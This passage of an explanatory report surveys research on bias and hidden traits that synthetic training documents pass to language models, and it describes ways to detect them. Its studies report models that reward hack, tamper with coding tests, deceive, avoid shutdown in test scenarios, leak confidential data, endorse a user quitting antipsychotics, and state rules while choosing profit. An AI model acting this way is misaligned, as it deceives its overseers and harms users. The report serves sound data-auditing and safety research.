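Generators also have their own leanings. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine models write 56,700 news articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed significantly from base models, which have not had that training. Most generators of synthetic documents are trained to follow instructions, so this bias is hard to avoid.

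Training new models on generated text can strengthen a bias, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), demographic bias grew over successive rounds of training, while the models' knowledge scores held steady and their predictions of the training text improved. The bias grew most when the researchers kept updating the same model with synthetic text.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found a different effect on political slant when it trained small models on tweets written by earlier models. The share of politically neutral tweets rose over the rounds, apparently because the models avoided strong political statements. The remaining lean depended partly on the model, with Falcon3-1B ending slightly further left than Llama-3.2-1B. Repeated training on model output can therefore weaken the political opinions in the human text as well as exaggerate them.

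### Narrow advice and broad political opinions

The most direct evidence on slanted but accurate text comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each about a single subject such as economics or workplace policy. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers from a chosen point of view without naming parties or politicians, and the researchers then checked by hand that the answers were factually defensible and on topic.

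To measure the effect, they asked the model about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, before and after finetuning. A judge model placed each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. The shift is

shift = average score after finetuning − average score before

| Training answers | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
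| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that stresses structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

The business advice covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, yet it shifted the model's opinions about three quarters as far as the economics answers did. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. All these models scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard arithmetic test.

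The size of the effect depends on the model and the measurement. Training on the same economics answers moved Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. On an outside survey of political opinions, GPT-4.1 scored +0.05 before training, +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training.

Some finetuned models also gave extreme answers to leading questions, including claims about race and intelligence and defenses of political violence. The extremism score of the model trained on right-leaning economics rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left views, so ideology can't be the whole explanation. Finetuning may have made the model more willing to go along with any leading question.

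Two other datasets are closer to the bridge example because their facts were accurate and the problem was only emphasis or tone. One contained 50 pieces of marketing advice for food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the answers stressed whatever favored the product. After training on them, the model pushed back less when users expressed dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. It endorsed one user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic drugs.

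The other dataset gave accurate answers about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine. Training on it lowered the pushback score to 0.58. It also moved the model's answers about health 0.48 toward credulity on a 0-to-1 scale, while training on the same content in a scientific tone moved them slightly the other way. But answers to the control questions also moved by 0.27, so the judge was probably reacting partly to the model's new style, which makes the drop in pushback better evidence of harm.

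These experiments used small sets of slanted examples, usually without other data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and still moved significantly in all ten categories of political and cultural questions, while the right-leaning one did so in only two. Slanted documents would usually make up a much smaller part of a full corpus, so these results don't show how much a few slanted textbook chapters would matter.

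### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's behavior follows the way its training documents describe AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated two sets of documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks and one in which it never does. The documents discuss the behavior but contain no examples of it.

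Several Claude models were trained either on documents describing reward hacking as common or on documents describing it as absent. Haiku reward hacked in 4.1% of responses before this training, 7.2% after the first set, and 2.9% after the second. Both sets used vocabulary related to reward hacking about equally often, so the topic alone can't explain the difference.

More realistic training afterwards removed most of the harm. The model tampered with coding tests no more often than usual, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one setup. Reward hacking stayed slightly elevated, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers first gave models training that left almost no reward-seeking behavior, then rewarded them for cheating. Models that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents started cheating more readily, which shows that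 an influence can remain even when an ordinary test doesn't detect it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic news articles, lectures, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act either well or badly. For another model, they used software to remove most discussion of AI from the text.

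The researchers then gave each model scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. One group of scenarios matched the synthetic documents. The other came from textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents about them.

| Training text | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
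| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time after training in following instructions and preferences. The ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time after the same training. The effect of the negative documents did not last. After the same training, the model that had read them chose badly less often than the ordinary model.

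In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of this work on a larger scale. It trained models similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents, then gave them reasoning training. Small differences remained on the multiple-choice scenarios. In realistic conversations, neither set of documents consistently led to better behavior, and when the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On most conversation tests, models trained on either set behaved better than a model trained on neither, so exposure to the topic may have mattered more than the documents' outlook.

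The amount of text probably doesn't explain the different results, because Tice and colleagues still found a large effect when they added only 500 million tokens near the end of training. But they tested smaller models with simple two-way choices and did not include reasoning training.

A few later examples can outweigh many documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair charter, then on 8,192 sample decisions that were consistent with both the charter and maximizing profit. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the samples (2%) to favor profit cut that rate to 13%.

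The reverse also held, though less strongly. Documents about profit-seeking dispatchers made a model choose profit 92% of the time, and 164 samples favoring the charter reduced this to 46%. Documents therefore seem to influence a model most when later training doesn't address the same choice. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior did not protect a model from becoming misaligned after it learned to cheat.

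Documents can also affect what a model learns from later, neutral examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then finetuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transportation, while the second favored more pro-American political positions. A claim check on the cheese statements would have given the same result for both copies.

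Most of these documents describe invented AI systems or policies, so the experiments don't separate the effects of slant and falsehood as well as the supplement data does. But much of the text is fiction, which exposes a gap in claim checking. VeriScore extracts almost no claims from stories, so a developer who checks only claims would pass stories about treacherous AI as well as stories about honest AI.

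### Traits that no sentence states

A generator can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for one animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student also came to prefer the animal.

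The proposed explanation depends on the generator and the student starting from the same original model. The generator is that model with a small change to its weights, and the change affects everything it writes, including numbers. Learning to imitate those numbers tends to move the student's weights in the same direction, so the student acquires the preference too.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared origin matters. They trained pairs of small models that differed in starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical gain in those cases.

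| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the chosen animal. The first four rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared origin, but it is usually much stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

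Whether the student and generator came from the same model mattered less when the student learned from the generator's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. Students from the same model then had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers use this technique to train small models from large ones, but a corpus of synthetic documents contains only the text.

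In the Pythia models, much of the signal came from how often the generator used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Because the signal is spread thinly across the data, a verifier has no single sentence to flag. The experiments tested only preferences for animals, trees and colors, so they don't show that political views spread as easily.

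Dixit (2026) studied a more harmful trait in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, using a generator and a student from different companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated roughly 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools, some with harmful steps such as stopping another agent's program. Dixit finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these records, then tested how often the finetuned model leaked confidential information in a simulated company.

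| Training records | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Written with harmful steps, which Gemini then removed | 24.6% |
| Written with harmful steps | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start did much less damage, so something about the original instructions must have remained in the steps left after filtering. Dixit found no hint of bad intent in the tool names and could not tell whether the trait was in the wording or the order of the steps.

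The result comes from a single prompt, and the same models showed no scheming in other tests. Even so, a developer who finds that a generator had slanted instructions should regenerate the documents instead of deleting the worst sentences.

### Comparing coverage with other sources

To check for omissions, software can collect independent sources on a subject, list the facts they report, and count how many appear in the document. The records behind the two bridge paragraphs contain four facts in the bridge's favor and six against it. The first paragraph includes all four favorable facts and one unfavorable one (the rust), while the second includes all six unfavorable facts and no favorable ones. The software can send documents with such a large imbalance to a reviewer.

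If most of the sources in the collection come from one government's outlets, a fair document will look slanted. Counting each original source only once reduces this problem.

The same method works for encyclopedias written by models, such as xAI's Grokipedia, because Wikipedia has a human-edited article on many of the same subjects. A developer can compare which sources the two articles cite, how many of those sources belong to governments or campaign groups, and which facts appear in only one version. Differences help the developer decide which passages to examine, but they don't establish which article is slanted. The comparison is worth making before using such an encyclopedia as a seed, because expanding its articles would spread their emphasis through thousands of documents. The developer should also check how often these pages appear in its web crawl and search results.

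### Classifiers, swapped prompts and mixed generators

Classifiers can flag slanted wording. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) distinguishes 27 types of bias in news and trains models to detect them. A classifier given only one article can catch "claimed three lives", but it can't detect that the article left out the new cables.

Models used as judges largely agree on which way an answer leans politically. Graham and colleagues asked six models from different companies which of two answers leaned further right or left, without showing them the intended labels. The models' choices matched the labels in 92% of 3,107 judgments. When three other models rescored the main experiment, their results correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 to 0.99. But judges that agree can still be biased. Trhlik and Stenetorp found that language models showed political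 bias both when classifying articles and when writing them.

A developer can test a generator for slant by swapping the sides in a prompt. For example, the developer can ask for one article on the case for tolls and another on the case against them, then compare their length, hedging and use of evidence. If only one article carries a warning, the generator is applying unequal skepticism. Some differences are justified, because an article on the case for a flat earth should contain more warnings than an article on the case for a round earth.

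Using several generators should dilute any trait that only one of them has, but it won't remove a lean they share, and instruction-following models appear to share one. In Dixit's experiment, harmless records from Gemini and from Claude each raised the rate of leaking, so a mixture would probably have raised it too. Hidden traits usually pass most strongly between copies of the same model, so it is also sensible to avoid generators that share an origin with the model being trained.

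### Predicting the effect before training

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people and models can predict the side effects of training on a dataset by reading it. They assembled 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but cause one of eight behaviors, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose a behavior from the list for each. In 63% of trials, they chose a behavior that the dataset did cause, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

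Sol's score looks better than it is because many datasets caused several behaviors, and when Sol missed the main one, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the datasets. It named the main behavior in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. Sol and the researchers also knew that each dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list, but a developer has neither advantage. However, Ye and colleagues had looked for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so ordinary slant may be easier to spot.

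Putting a few training examples in a model's prompt and seeing how its answers change takes less compute than training on the data. Graham and colleagues found that five examples usually indicated the direction of the shift that training later produced, but often understated its size. For right-leaning economics, the examples produced little of the shift that training caused on other subjects. A change in the answers is therefore a useful warning, but the data may still shift the model's opinions even if the answers don't change.

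Training a small model is slower but tests the data more directly. The developer asks the model a fixed set of questions, trains it on a sample of the corpus and asks the same questions again. A second copy should train on the same amount of trusted text about the same subjects, because any finetuning changes some answers. Control questions with no political or moral content help reveal changes that are only stylistic.

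Every dataset in the collection by Ye and colleagues had already affected a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they trained five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had a significant effect on all five. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers trained a model on the same data again, so a developer should repeat the test with different random settings.

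Those figures cover only cases where a small model showed an effect, so they don't measure how often a larger model changes when a small one doesn't. This happened in the trading experiments. Baines and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on up to 50 million tokens of text and found no effect at any amount, although such documents did affect their larger models. The test model should therefore be as close as the budget allows to the one the developer plans to train.

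The questions should also test the model's choices, not just its stated opinions. After training on the 164 profit-seeking samples, the dispatcher model still recited the charter and expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, but it usually chose the profitable crew, so a survey of its opinions would have missed the change.

### Disagreement about what is neutral

All these checks need a standard of neutrality, but judges who agree that one text leans further left than another may still disagree about where the middle is. Graham and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had designed to be balanced, and it moved to the right. They concluded that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model. But they also note that language models typically lean left, so the same shift could have come from neutral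 data and a slanted original model.

Balance can mean equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence. The two standards give similar results on a question of taste and very different ones on whether vaccines cause autism. Avoiding opinions altogether can also misrepresent a subject. As the generated tweets became more neutral with each round, they gave a less accurate picture of what people write about politics.

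A developer can avoid part of the dispute by measuring change from a fixed starting model instead of distance from an ideal center. For the rest, having people with opposing views separately rate the same sample of documents can help. If they agree that a passage is slanted, the developer can fix it with some confidence. If each side thinks the passage favors the other, rewriting it probably won't resolve the complaints, and the developer would do better to attribute the disputed judgments to the people who hold them.
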